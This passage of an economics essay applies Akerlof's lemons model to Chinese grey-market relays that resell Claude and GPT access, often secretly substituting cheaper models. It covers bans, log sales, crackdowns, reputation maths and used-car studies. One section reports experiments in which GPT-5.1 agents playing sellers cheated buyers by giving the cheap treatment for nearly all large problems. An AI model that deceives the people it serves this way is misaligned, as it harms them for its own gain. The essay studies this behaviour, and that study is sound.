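The cost of genuine access changes from day to day because free and stolen accounts run out and developers close them. With a subscription, one more genuine answer costs the relay nothing until customers reach the usage limits, whereas an answer from a paid substitute costs something. After that, the relay has to buy another account, make customers wait or send their requests elsewhere. Tech星球 reports that some relays switch to weaker models when traffic is heaviest, as one would expect from these costs.

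Account bans have a larger effect. Suppose a $200 plan supplies $4,000 worth of answers in a month at list prices, so that each dollar's worth costs the relay $0.05. If the developer bans the account after three days, when it has supplied only $400 worth, that cost rises to $0.50, while the cost of the substitute stays the same. Bans can therefore restore the cost difference that Akerlof's argument depends on, and a relay that was willing to supply genuine Claude may have a strong reason to switch to the substitute later the same day.

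Bans raise relays' costs less when relays can replace the banned accounts quickly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and Qian writes that suppliers can have a new proxy running within hours of a ban. Identity checks make each replacement account more expensive, at least for Claude.

How often sellers replace Claude is evidence of what it costs them, because they would have no financial reason to replace it if the genuine model were always as cheap as a substitute. Fang and colleagues flagged four of the five Claude Opus endpoints in their detailed results. Hvoy, a website that tests relays for customers, told Tech星球 that Claude was the model most often adulterated, at about 60% of the relays it had checked, and that cheaper relays tended to be worse. Hvoy's figure is rough, because customers probably test the relays they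 already suspect and Hvoy benefits from the suspicion. Still, both results suggest that for many sellers genuine Claude remains more expensive than the alternatives, at least some of the time. Akerlof's cost premise seems to hold for Claude more often than for models that relays can easily obtain.

### Income from users' logs

A relay can also earn money by selling prompts and answers, all of which pass through its server. For coding agents, these include source code, engineering decisions and corrections. A developer of a rival model might pay for such records because they are useful for distillation.

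This income could keep genuine sellers in the market. If the record of a genuine answer sells for 0.3 and the record of a substitute's answer sells for nothing, the net cost of genuine access falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the genuine share needed to break even falls from 0.5 to about 0.13. A seller then saves 0.25 by substituting, down from 0.55. A relay that earns enough from selling these records could even sell access below cost.

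However, buyers of logs, like buyers of access, may not know which model wrote an answer, so a relay could sell them Qwen's answers as Claude's. If it succeeds, substitution saves the full 0.55 again.

Sources disagree about how common log sales are. Several Chinese developers told Qian that reselling access serves mainly to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs, though Qian adds that systematic collection and sale remain unverified. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without a clear origin. Shao, the lawyer, says that some operators sell complete conversations to model companies, and attributes relays' low prices to these sales. A partner in Hvoy told Tech星球 that third parties often ask relays for their data, but that most relays keep no logs because they know selling them is illegal.

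None of these sources gives a price for the logs, so the 0.3 above is only an illustration. Qian argues that a relay can charge 5% or 10% of list price only if it also earns income from logs, but that doesn't follow if the relay's accounts are free, as Qian says some are.

Relays have other income too. According to Tech星球, about 90% of customers who buy a 199-yuan package never use it up, and the operator keeps the difference. Coach Xiaoping says people who earned a million yuan a month from relays made much of it by teaching others to run them. A seller with this other income may keep a relay open at prices too low for one that depends on the resale margin.

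### The developers' absence

The developers are the most conspicuous sellers missing from the Chinese market, and their own regional bans keep them out. Akerlof's argument cannot explain their absence, because buyers trust a developer's endpoint and would presumably pay list price for it.

These bans also exclude most of the companies that might otherwise resell lawfully. Anthropic's ownership rule, for example, closed a loophole that had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies keep their access. Much of the genuine supply that buyers in China lack was therefore never in the resale market, so a fall in the pooled price did not drive it out.

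### Closures before the crackdown

Zhang and colleagues recorded four closures. Two happened before their measurements ended in December 2025 and two happened later. There is no sign that the faithful services closed first. The researchers recorded the services' status in April 2026, so the closures probably came before the Chinese authorities' public warning in June and were not caused by it. Other possible explanations include price competition, account bans and loss of interest.

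Many relay operators may never have intended to stay in business. The TMTPost essay says that small sites often live for one to three months, take customers' prepayments, disappear and come back under another domain. Tech星球 reports that some operators run off with customers' balances when income is at its peak. Akerlof's sellers, by contrast, leave because they cannot make a profit.

### The price war

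Starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan by Mo's estimate, and using the software takes little skill. One factory worker followed a tutorial and soon had customers adding 1,000 to 10,000 yuan a day to their balances. So many others have started relays that, according to Mo, a relay that stays out of the price war gets no customers. Mo has seen competitors resell free credit at a multiplier of 0.03.

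Resellers also faced pressure from well-funded entrants. Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency company Tron, opened a relay on 1 May 2026, promising a subsidy of at least 100,000 yuan a day, and said a week later that it had more than 1.7 million registered users. Official prices were also falling, which left resellers less room to undercut them. DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent, and OpenAI was considering large cuts.

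Tech星球 says that the margin left on supply from regular channels is about 30% and that more and more small operators are leaving. One closed after a week because margins were low and it had few steady customers.

These departures resemble those in Akerlof's model, since sellers with expensive supply leave and sellers with cheap supply stay. But free entry and cheap accounts would reduce margins even if every buyer could identify every model. According to the TMTPost essay, relays that use stolen cards and free credits have operating costs near zero and undercut lawful providers. Nobody has measured how much uncertainty about quality contributes, but it may make this worse, because a reseller who pays for genuine access cannot easily persuade customers that they get anything more for the higher price.

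### Bans, a detention and a warning

Account bans can shut down a relay. A practitioner told Tech星球 that some small relays sell only GPT, and that batches of them disappear whenever OpenAI bans many accounts in a short time.

Police action frightened other sellers. In May 2026 a relay operator in Shanghai posted a closure notice saying that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. He wrote that he was out on bail and expected to be convicted, that the relay had made no money, and that he could not refund his customers. The detention must have begun by late April if he had already spent 37 days in custody when he posted the notice, though Tech星球 and the TMTPost essay date it to May.

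An operator whom China Newsweek calls Tang Ke saw competitors read the notice and hurriedly close relays they had run for months. Shao estimates that someone with monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan and more than 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison. In its 8 June warning about relays, the Ministry of State Security also mentioned weak models sold as strong ones and hidden malicious code.

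Estimates of the crackdown's effect are rough. Practitioners quoted in the TMTPost essay, published in August, thought that 60% to 70% of the grey-market relays findable online had vanished within three months of the first signals in May. The essay also says that an unnamed security team rechecked a group of relays after six months and found that more than 70% of their domains no longer opened. If a constant share of the remaining relays closed each month, 70% in six months would mean about 45% in three. The crackdown may therefore have caused only part of the losses, although the two figures may cover different sites and the six months may overlap with the crackdown. Both figures count websites, so they may include operators who moved to a new domain and stayed in business.

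The trade itself survived. In early October IANS described the market for Claude in China as rapidly expanding. On 23 November Feldman and two co-authors wrote that resellers still advertised openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram.

Enforcement can nevertheless produce the same pattern as Akerlof's selection. A relay that supplies genuine Claude needs foreign accounts, which Anthropic can ban, and often has to evade technical controls, which Chinese prosecutors may treat as a crime. A relay that answers every request with a Chinese open-weight model risks a fraud complaint but has no foreign accounts to lose. Bans and arrests could remove the faithful sellers first, even if buyers knew what every relay was selling. If an audit found that relays that had shut down had been more faithful than surviving ones, that would fit the first of the five predictions above, but it would not by itself show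 that hidden quality was the cause.

### Plans for a dearer, authorised service

Tang, by contrast, responded to a new supplier requirement by building a platform on officially authorised models. In June 2026 Tang's upstream suppliers had begun refusing access to anyone without a Chinese internet licence, which requires a registered company with at least one million yuan in capital, specialist staff and security measures. Tang said the new platform would cost more than relays that run on free credit, but would be stable and unadulterated.

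Tang evidently expects some customers to pay more for better quality, though this would be a poor time to offer it if distrust alone governed the market. Licensing may help by keeping out competitors with almost no costs, and a registered company has more to lose if it cheats. Another founder told China Newsweek that their platform already offered more than 300 models, all with official authorisation.

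The evidence is thin, though, because Tang is one anonymous operator describing a service that had not opened. Fear of arrest also motivated Tang at least as much as demand for quality. According to Shao, a compliant platform can make agency agreements with Chinese developers but has no equivalent way to offer Claude or GPT. If so, Tang's service could increase the supply of genuine DeepSeek or Qwen while removing one more seller of American models. Another operator, based abroad and identified by the pseudonym Su Ning, moved from text models to video and image tools instead.

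### Data that would separate the causes

The three explanations for why sellers leave predict different results. To distinguish between them, a researcher would need to follow the same relays over time, test each model regularly, and record prices, supply costs and closing dates. They would also need to recognise operators who reopen under new names, perhaps from payment accounts or customer groups.

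| What to observe | Hidden quality drives exit | Enforcement drives exit | Cheap supply drives exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of closures | After buyers lose trust, for example when an audit exposes cheating | Soon after bans or arrests | After cheaper sellers enter |
| Resale prices | Fall while the cost of genuine access holds steady | Rise as accounts become scarce | Fall along with sellers' costs |
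| Faithful sellers whose customers can test the model | Mostly stay | Leave too | Leave if their own supply is expensive |
| Resale of DeepSeek, which needs no foreign accounts | Faithful sellers leave here as well | Few additional closures | Depends on the supply of cheap credits |

Comparing relays with different customers would be the most informative. Two relays might buy from the same pool and face the same bans, but one might sell to companies that test their endpoints and the other to students who do not. If only the second stopped offering genuine access, hidden quality would be the most likely reason.

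Existing price reports allow only a rough check. Qian put the usual low price for Claude at a tenth of list price in May 2026, before most of the reported closures. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, gave the same figure for American models in October. If the crackdown had removed most of the supply for good, prices should have risen between those dates. The surviving relays may have taken on the customers of those that closed, or the closed relays may have reopened. Two headline prices also cannot show whether buyers were still getting the same model.

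## How buyers respond when they cannot tell

Akerlof's used-car buyers know what share of the cars are lemons and lower their bids accordingly, which drives away the owners of good cars. Buyers of model access may respond to doubt in other ways, most of which affect genuine sellers differently.

### Trusting, leaving, testing and returning

In the worked example, a genuine answer is worth 1.0 to the buyer and costs 0.6 to supply, while a substitute is worth 0.2 and costs 0.05. A buyer who trusts every label will pay up to 1.0 for either. At that price, a genuine seller earns 0.40 per request and has no reason to leave the market, but a seller who substitutes earns 0.95. A buyer who receives a substitute has paid 1.0 for something worth 0.2.

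Many researchers seem to have trusted the label. Zhang and colleagues found shadow APIs by searching for code that replaced the official web address with a reseller's but kept the official model's name. As an illustration, they suggest that redoing one paper's experiments would cost $50 to $500 in access and about $2,000 in the researcher's time. If so, a buyer who wrongly trusts the label can lose far more than the price of the tokens.

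Doubtful buyers may instead leave for an official endpoint or an open-weight model. Suppose an open-weight model from a trusted host is worth 0.4 to a buyer and costs 0.1. The buyer gains 0.3 by using it, so the most they will pay a relay is

(0.2 + 0.8*q*) − 0.3 = 0.8*q* − 0.1,

where *q* is again the genuine share. A genuine seller then needs a share of at least 0.875 to cover its costs, compared with 0.5 if the buyer has no such alternative. Other developers leave without giving up Claude. Qian reports that some, worried about privacy, have built their own proxies and published the instructions.

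When buyers leave, the price may not fall. Suppose 60 of a relay's 100 customers trust it and will pay 0.8 per request, while the other 40 will pay only 0.4. A relay that substitutes a model costing 0.05 per request earns 60 × 0.75 = 45 at the higher price and 100 × 0.35 = 35 at the lower one, so it keeps the higher price. A genuine seller also keeps the higher price, because it would lose money at 0.4. Competition aside, the substituter gains from cutting its price only when fewer than 47 of the 100 customers trust it. Until then, distrust drives customers away but does not produce the falling price that Akerlof's argument relies on.

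When buyers bid less or leave the market, they hurt honest and dishonest sellers alike. Buyers who test the model, or who return only to sellers that have served them well, stop buying from the sellers that fail them. Only these responses reward an individual seller for supplying the named model.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge the number of lemons well enough to respond as Akerlof assumed. The researchers recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each made ten decisions in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned straight away whether the answer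 was right, and each correct answer earned 30 coins.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The ten systems included three, six or nine lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. Another 30 participants faced nine lemons and also saw a data-quality score, which let them identify the one good system. The researchers renewed the pool after every decision, so nobody could go back to a system that had worked.

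Delegating was free, but it meant giving up the chance to answer, and the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time. The table compares this with the results of choosing at random from all the systems or only from those with a high accuracy score. The last column is calculated from the published counts. It combines participants who saw the accuracy score with those who saw only names, since the two groups delegated at similar rates.

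| Lemons among ten systems | Random choice correct | Choice by accuracy score correct | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted too little. With three lemons, most would have done better to delegate every time, yet they kept 40% of the decisions. With nine, they should almost never have delegated, but they still delegated a third of their decisions. Without disclosure, participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly with practice.

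The accuracy score helped people choose a better system but did not change how often they delegated. It added about 1.2 correct answers in every ten decisions when there were three lemons and 0.8 when there were six, but had no significant effect when there were nine. Even participants with full disclosure, who could pick a system that was right 90% of the time, delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, each of them got about five fewer correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. If relay customers feel the same way, some would stay away even with a perfect identity test.

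Relay customers often get less feedback than these participants did, because nobody tells them after each request whether the answer was right. But many are programmers with money at stake, and a substitute model is rarely as bad as a system that fails 85% of the time. The experiment also fixed the price and the supply of systems, so it could not show good sellers leaving.

Substitutes might sell without any fall in price if buyers overestimate how many answers are genuine. Suppose only 10% of resold answers are genuine, but buyers believe the share is 60%. They will pay 0.68 per answer, although the average answer is worth only 0.28. A genuine seller still covers its cost of 0.6, and a substituter makes a profit of 0.63 per request. Overuse also supports the price, because a seller with plenty of customers has no reason to offer a discount.

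The opposite mistake, underestimating quality, can drive genuine sellers out of a market that could have supported them. If 70% of answers are genuine but buyers believe only 45% are, they will pay 0.56 for an average answer worth 0.76, and genuine sellers will lose money. If buyers make both mistakes, prices will be too high in bad markets and too low in good ones, and a steady price will be a poor indicator of quality.

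### Language models as buyers

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 to play both buyers and sellers. In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers, and each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be large or small. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either kind of problem, while a cheap treatment cost 2 and solved only a small problem. Solving the problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6. Only the seller knew which treatment the buyer needed. A reseller of model access is in a similar position, since it can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one that is sometimes good enough.

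In markets with a single round and no rules, trade mostly collapsed. Buyers avoided sellers with no particular instructions and sellers told to maximise their own income or to be fair. They bought only from sellers told to maximise the two sides' combined income, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money. When a liability rule forced sellers to solve the problem, every buyer took part.

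A rule that let buyers verify which treatment they got worked less well. Under this rule, sellers with no instructions attracted every customer but kept using the cheap treatment for large problems. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had already found no successful trades between language models when sellers were not liable. Human buyers in that study were generally less willing to buy from language models than from humans unless sellers were liable. They returned when they could see the objective a human seller had given the model, because they could then choose sellers whose objective took buyers into account.

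Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted 16 rounds. Sellers soon cut their prices, and when sellers were told to maximise their own income, almost every buyer took part from the fourth round onward. But sellers kept cheating. Those with no instructions gave the cheap treatment for 99.8% of large problems when buyers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next, and for 87% when they could. In a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, human sellers under nearly the same rules did so 73% and 64% of the time, respectively.

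When sellers were identifiable and maximised their own income, the four buyers in a market earned a total of 55 over the 16 rounds, but would have earned 102 if they had never bought anything. They kept buying because the price was low and did not consider what the seller gained by cheating. These results come from one model and a particular set of prompts, but a relay market could plausibly settle into the same pattern, with low prices, many customers and persistent substitution.

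In theory, the fixed number of rounds makes reputation worthless to self-interested sellers. A seller has nothing to protect in round 16, the last, so buyers expect to be cheated then, however the seller behaved before. That removes the reason for honesty in round 15, then in round 14, and so on back to the start. A relay operator who plans to close next month also knows when the last round will be, though customers do not.

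### When reputation keeps a seller honest

In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how repeat business can keep sellers honest without courts or inspectors. The price has to include a premium over the cost of good quality, because a seller that only breaks even loses nothing when its customers leave. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that new sellers must supply good quality at the price of bad quality until buyers know them, and that the later premium repays this early loss.

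Suppose a relay charges *p* per request, a genuine answer costs it *g* and a substitute costs *s*. Each customer who is receiving substitutes finds out with probability *d* in any period and leaves for good. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Each customer is then worth

(*p* − *g*) ÷ (1 − δ)

to an honest relay, and

(*p* − *s*) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − *d*))

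to one that substitutes every time. Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which is true when

*d* ≥ ((1 − δ) ÷ δ) × ((*g* − *s*) ÷ (*p* − *g*)).

Suppose the price is 0.8, the discount factor is 0.9, and serving a customer costs an honest relay 0.6 and a substituter 0.05. A customer is then worth 2.0 to the honest relay and would be worth 7.5 to a substituter that was never caught. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of detection is about 0.31 or more per period. The table shows how this threshold changes with price, cost and discount factor.

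| Price | Cost of a genuine answer | Discount factor | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Impossible |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Impossible |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

With a cost of 0.6, cheating is more profitable than honesty at any price below about 0.66, even if customers catch every cheat within a period. The price war therefore weakens reputation as a deterrent, because it shrinks the profit that an honest relay would lose by cheating. Reputation can deter cheating more strongly when prices are high, but a high price does not prove that the seller is honest.

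A relay can also cheat on only some requests, which saves it less but makes customers less likely to notice. *What the Middleman Delivers* reports simulations in which GPT-6 Luna secretly answered some of the requests meant for GPT-6 Astra. The test caught this 77.7% of the time when Luna handled half the requests, but only 4% of the time when it handled a quarter. With the costs in the example, deterrence would require a detection rate of 15% when half the requests are diverted and 8% when a quarter are. A customer who ran this test once per period would therefore make it unprofitable to replace half the answers, but not a quarter.

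False alarms weaken reputation further, because they drive customers away from honest relays too. If an honest relay loses 5% of its customers each period to mistaken suspicion, the detection rate needed for honesty to pay rises from 0.31 to 0.49.

A relay's past results seem to help buyers predict its later ones. *What the Middleman Delivers* tested 20 relays and retested 19 of them 11 to 18 days later, flagging those whose answers differed enough from the official model's. Of the nine retested relays that had been flagged in the first round, six were flagged again. Of the ten that had passed, two were flagged in the second round. A customer who returned only to relays that had passed would have avoided six of the eight later failures. The numbers are small, and some relays may have changed their suppliers between the tests.

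### Anonymous, prepaid and short-lived sellers

A discount factor of 0.9 can also represent a 90% chance that the relay will still be open in the next period, and so an expected life of ten periods. Small relays often last only one to three months. If the operator expects to stay open for 90 days and the other figures stay the same, honesty is more profitable than cheating only if a cheated customer would find out within about 32 days on average. If the operator expects to stay open for 30 days, the limit is ten or eleven days.

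Many customers would take longer than that. Qian reports that users usually notice a swap only on complex tasks, when the answers seem "dumbed-down" (降智), and that they have no clear way to prove it.

Anonymity weakens the punishment for cheating even when customers notice it. Shapiro's argument requires a new name to be worth less than an established one, but a relay costs only a few thousand yuan to start, and customers may not wait for it to build a record. Lenhard quotes a forum user who claimed to have carried 20 terabytes of traffic on their first day online. An operator who can replace lost customers that quickly loses little by being caught. If customers had a 50% chance of detecting cheating in each period, replacing a lost customer would have to cost the relay about 1.2 times the list price of a period's usage for honesty to be more profitable than cheating.

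Relays also take payment in advance, which gives an operator a reason to disappear. Suppose customers pay 0.8 per period, several periods at a time, and an honest relay spends 0.6 per period to serve them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a relay that has just received four periods' payment does slightly better by staying open, but one that has just received five periods' payment does better by closing and keeping the money. Customers can limit this risk by keeping small balances, but bulk discounts encourage larger ones.

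Buyers could make up for much of this by sharing information. Suppose a relay has 100 customers and each has a 1% chance per month of discovering a substitution. If the relay loses only the customers who discover it themselves, cheating is very profitable. But if all the customers would leave after one reported a substitution, the relay has a 63% chance of losing everyone within a month. Reputation in this market therefore depends heavily on whether buyers can find and believe one another's reports.

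### Rankings, reviews and "pure-blood" Claude

Relay customers share complaints on social media, where 中国新闻周刊 found users accusing relays of secretly swapping models, giving worse service after payment and disappearing. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, noticed discrepancies that few customers would know to look for: some relays' response formats, error messages and metadata did not match those of the official endpoint. Liu told the magazine that such differences show the relay is doing more than passing messages along, but do not prove wrongdoing.

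The rankings that buyers can consult mostly do not show whether a relay supplies the model it advertises. Qian describes community lists that rank the best-known relays by current price and uptime, and Lenhard found price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes. A relay could rank higher on both price and uptime by substituting a Chinese open-weight model for Claude.

Price rankings also leave out the extra tokens that some relays bill. *What the Middleman Delivers* found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint for identical requests. At one of them, the researchers confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. An extra 4,200 input tokens would raise the price of the GPT-5 request used earlier from 1.25 to about 1.78 cents. A customer of a relay advertising 50% off would then save only 29%.

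Sellers evidently know that buyers worry about substitution. One advertisement quoted in 中国新闻周刊 offers "pure-blood Claude" (纯血Claude) with a free trial and a multiplier of 0.07. But a dishonest seller can make this claim as easily as an honest one, so buyers have no reason to believe it. They can test the service during the free trial, but the relay can supply genuine Claude then and switch models afterwards. That would fit the complaints about service getting worse after payment.

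Reviews are a poor guide when sellers can write them. In June 2026, a blogger called 咸蛋超人 posted a comparison of twelve relays on the Taiwanese site udn and named one the winner after two weeks of testing. Twelve days later, *大模型API调用贵到哭？* (辗转反侧, 2026) also described two weeks of testing and chose the same winner. Both posts open with the same sentence, which compares official access to a first-class flight and the winning relay to business class on a high-speed train. But they list different discounts for the relay on GPT-4o, 71% in one post and 50% in the other. The later post also includes an invitation code worth $2 in credit.

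These posts are almost certainly advertisements. The pages had only five and two views, so they may have been written for search engines. They could also influence chatbots that search the web. *What the Middleman Delivers* found some of its relays by asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for recommendations, and customers can do the same. Buyers can also use test sites such as TokenAPI Scan, but these advertise too. For example, 中华网's *2026年AI中转站平台深度盘点* (2026) is a promotional article for a rival site.

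### Tiers priced by source

Some relays charge different prices for the same model depending on where the access comes from. One relay's price table covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is probably a few years old. Its cheapest option is a mixture of sources at the standard rate. Reverse-engineered access to ChatGPT's website costs 1.4 times as much, access through Microsoft's Azure 1.5 times, and "pure official" access three times. The rates may be in the site's own credit, so only their ratios are informative.

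These tiers suggest that some buyers will pay extra for a more reliable source instead of lowering their bids for everything. The relay promises high speed and capacity for the official tier, which a heavy user can check. The source is harder to verify than the model's identity. If the mixed tier also supplies genuine GPT-4, buyers cannot tell the two tiers apart by testing which model they get, and the relay could fill official orders from the cheaper pool and keep the difference in price. The table also offers "pure official" Claude, but the description of that tier mentions only OpenAI channels.

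Newer evidence suggests that paying more does improve a buyer's chances. Fang and colleagues found that Claude failed their test more often in relays' cheap tiers than in the expensive ones. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, the first round of tests flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than 95% of the official price, but only two of the ten that charged about the official price or more. If price had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time. The researchers did not choose the relays at random and included only relays that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal, so the result may not apply to those that serve mainly Chinese customers.

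Although Zhang and colleagues' price data are inconclusive, a higher price seems to be a useful but unreliable sign of genuine access. Some buyers can use it to avoid the worst sellers, and faithful relays can survive by serving these buyers. Price would become less useful as a sign if more buyers relied on it, because relays that substitute other models could raise their prices too.

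## What studies of used-car markets found

Akerlof chose used cars as an example because they were concrete and easy to understand, and he did not claim the example was realistic. Economists have since tested his theory on cars, pickup trucks and auctions. Most found some adverse selection, whether in old vehicles, in sales between strangers, in engines and transmissions, or in cars that owners sell soon after buying them. None found a used-car market that had closed.

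### What a test has to compare

Researchers rarely see the good cars that owners decided not to sell, so they have to test for adverse selection indirectly. Emons and Sheldon (2002), in *The Market for Used Cars*, divide these tests into two groups. Some compare quality, because adverse selection should make the cars that are sold worse than average. Others compare prices, because buyers who suspect hidden faults in a car should pay less for it than for others that look the same.

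A difference in quality does not by itself show that a used-car market fits the lemons model, because a full test also has to show that buyers did not know what they were getting. Lacko (1986), in *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market*, points out that mechanics can repair a bad car cheaply and may buy one knowingly, so bad cars could trade more often than good ones even if everyone knew their condition. According to Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Durables and lemons*, Emons and Sheldon later tested for both adverse selection and buyers' uncertainty in Swiss car sales, and the results supported the lemons model.

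Visible wear is another complication, and it caused a dispute about pickup trucks. In 1982 the economist Eric Bond used a 1977 census survey to compare trucks bought used with trucks still owned by their first buyers. After allowing for age and mileage, he found no significant difference in how often the two groups needed major engine repairs.

Two other economists, Michael Pratt and George Hoffer, used the same sample of more than 13,000 trucks but compared those bought used within the past year with all the others. The recently bought trucks cost more to maintain, and Pratt and Hoffer concluded that this was a lemons market. But they did not adjust for age and mileage. Old trucks need more repairs even when sellers hide nothing, and buyers can see that the trucks are old. Bond repeated the comparison in 1984 and found no difference among trucks less than ten years old. Among trucks more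 than ten years old, the recently traded ones had higher repair costs.

Accounts of this exchange differ. Hoffer and Pratt (1987), in *Used Vehicles, Lemons Markets, and Used Car Rules*, write that Bond again found no lemons market. Lacko reports the exception for older trucks, as does Genesove (1993) in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*. Lacko and Genesove are probably more reliable on this point, since neither took part in the dispute and Lacko gives the result by age.

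### Old cars bought from strangers

Lacko, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, could test whether a lemons problem existed and, if it didn't, why. Lacko compared 832 purchases by type of seller, using a telephone survey from late 1979 and early 1980 in which recent used-car buyers rated their car's mechanical condition at purchase from 1 to 10 and listed its repairs.

Strangers who advertise in a newspaper sell one car and never see the buyer again, so they have no reputation to protect. Friends and relatives will see the buyer again, and the buyer may already know the car's history. If sellers know about hidden faults, cars bought through advertisements should be worse than cars bought from friends. Dealers fall somewhere in between, and where they fall shows how well a commercial reputation works.

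Among cars one to seven years old, the source made almost no difference. Buyers spent an average of $108 on repairs to cars from strangers and $112 on cars from friends and relatives. Among cars eight to fifteen years old, the gap was large:

| Seller of the older car | Purchases | Average rating, out of 10 | Repaired since purchase | Average repair spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, through an advertisement | 58 | 5.5 | 62% | $265 |
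| Friend or relative | 115 | 6.6 | 37% | $80 |
| Dealer in new and used cars | 30 | 6.9 | 37% | $65 |
| Dealer in used cars only | 38 | 6.3 | 47% | $153 |

All three differences between strangers and friends were statistically significant, and remained so after Lacko adjusted for the car's age, mileage and visible condition. Dealers who also sold new cars did about as well as friends. Dealers who sold only used cars fell between friends and strangers, but the sample was too small to distinguish them clearly from either.

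Lacko found that a newer car's price was about 8% higher for each extra point in its buyer's rating of the body and interior, but had no relationship with its mechanical rating. Buyers evidently could not judge the mechanical condition before they paid. Sellers apparently could not judge it either, since newer cars bought from strangers were no worse than those bought from friends. When buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, good cars are not driven out of the market, because their owners do not know they are good.

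A relay that cannot tell what its account pool supplies may be in the same position as the owner of a three-year-old car.

Lacko could not use prices, as planned, to rule out the possibility that mechanics were knowingly buying bad older cars through advertisements. The price analysis needed fuel-economy data, which did not exist for the older models, so Lacko could run it only on the newer cars, where there was no difference in quality to explain.

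### Sellers with too much stock

Genesove looked for adverse selection at an American auction where dealers sell cars to one another. Bidders could look at the outside of a car in advance, but could not open its doors or hood. When the car reached the auction block, they could get in, check the mileage and see the engine running. The car left the block about a minute and a half after it arrived.

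A dealer may send a car to auction because it is bad, or because the dealer already has too many like it. Bidders can't tell which, but they do know what kind of dealer is selling. A new-car dealer takes many old cars in part exchange but mostly wants to sell recent ones, so it auctions good old cars along with bad ones. A dealer that sells only used cars can sell old cars to its own customers, so the ones it sends to auction are more suspect. If bidders reason like this, old cars from new-car dealers should sell for more than those from used-car dealers.

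Genesove surveyed dealers near the auction about how many of their trade-ins they sold wholesale, and recorded the winning bids on 893 cars in the summer of 1989. The last column below shows how much more bidders offered for a car from a new-car dealer, after adjusting for the model, mileage and conditions of sale.

| Model year | Trade-ins sold wholesale by new-car dealers | Trade-ins sold wholesale by used-car dealers | Estimated premium for new-car dealers (standard error) |
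|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 26% | 28% | 10% (17) |
| 1987 | 29% | 25% | −8% (10) |
| 1986 | 33% | 23% | −2% (6) |
| 1985 | 43% | 27% | 4% (6) |
| 1984 | 55% | 28% | 17% (7) |

The theory predicts the 1984 premium, which was worth about $400 on an average car of that year. But new-car dealers had offered only about 28 of the 1984 cars. The theory also predicts a premium for 1985, but there was no clear sign of one. When Genesove let the value of having had only one owner vary by model year, the 1984 premium fell to 14% and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Genesove calls the evidence weak, which seems fair.

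Having had only one previous owner raised a car's bids by 9%. Genesove suggests that this may be another sign of adverse selection, because a car that has been sold twice is one that two owners chose to sell.

### Hidden parts and cars sold unseen

A buyer may know a lot about one part of a car and almost nothing about another. Peterson and Schneider (2014), in *Adverse selection in the used-car market*, therefore treated a car as a collection of parts and used an American household survey to examine which cars changed hands and what their owners later repaired. They found adverse selection in the condition of the engine and the transmission, and in the air-conditioning during colder months, when a buyer has little chance to discover that it doesn't work. Genesove's summer bidders could test the air-conditioning but not the heater.

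Peterson and Schneider found sorting instead for the car's body, which buyers can inspect. People who care less about dents knowingly buy the dented cars. The paper *Beautiful Lemons*, which also uses repair rates from the household survey, found that the two processes can interact, so that better-looking cars may have worse hidden faults.

Resold model access also has visible and hidden parts. A customer notices slow answers at once but may never notice reduced reasoning or dropped context. If the pattern in cars carries over, relays would probably compete hardest on speed and price and cut back on reasoning. An attractive site and quick responses would then be no reason to trust a relay more.

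*‘Vettes and Lemons on EBay*, by Adams, Hosken and Newberry, tested for adverse selection in online auctions of Chevrolet Corvettes and found no evidence of it, according to Blundell and colleagues. Online auctions ought to have a severe lemons problem, because people bid on cars they have not seen. One test compared new cars with used ones. Another examined whether bidders behaved as though other people's bids contained information about a car's hidden quality. Bidders who believe this should bid less, for fear of winning a car that everyone else has correctly judged to be worth less, and may wait until the last moment to bid so that they don't reveal what they know.

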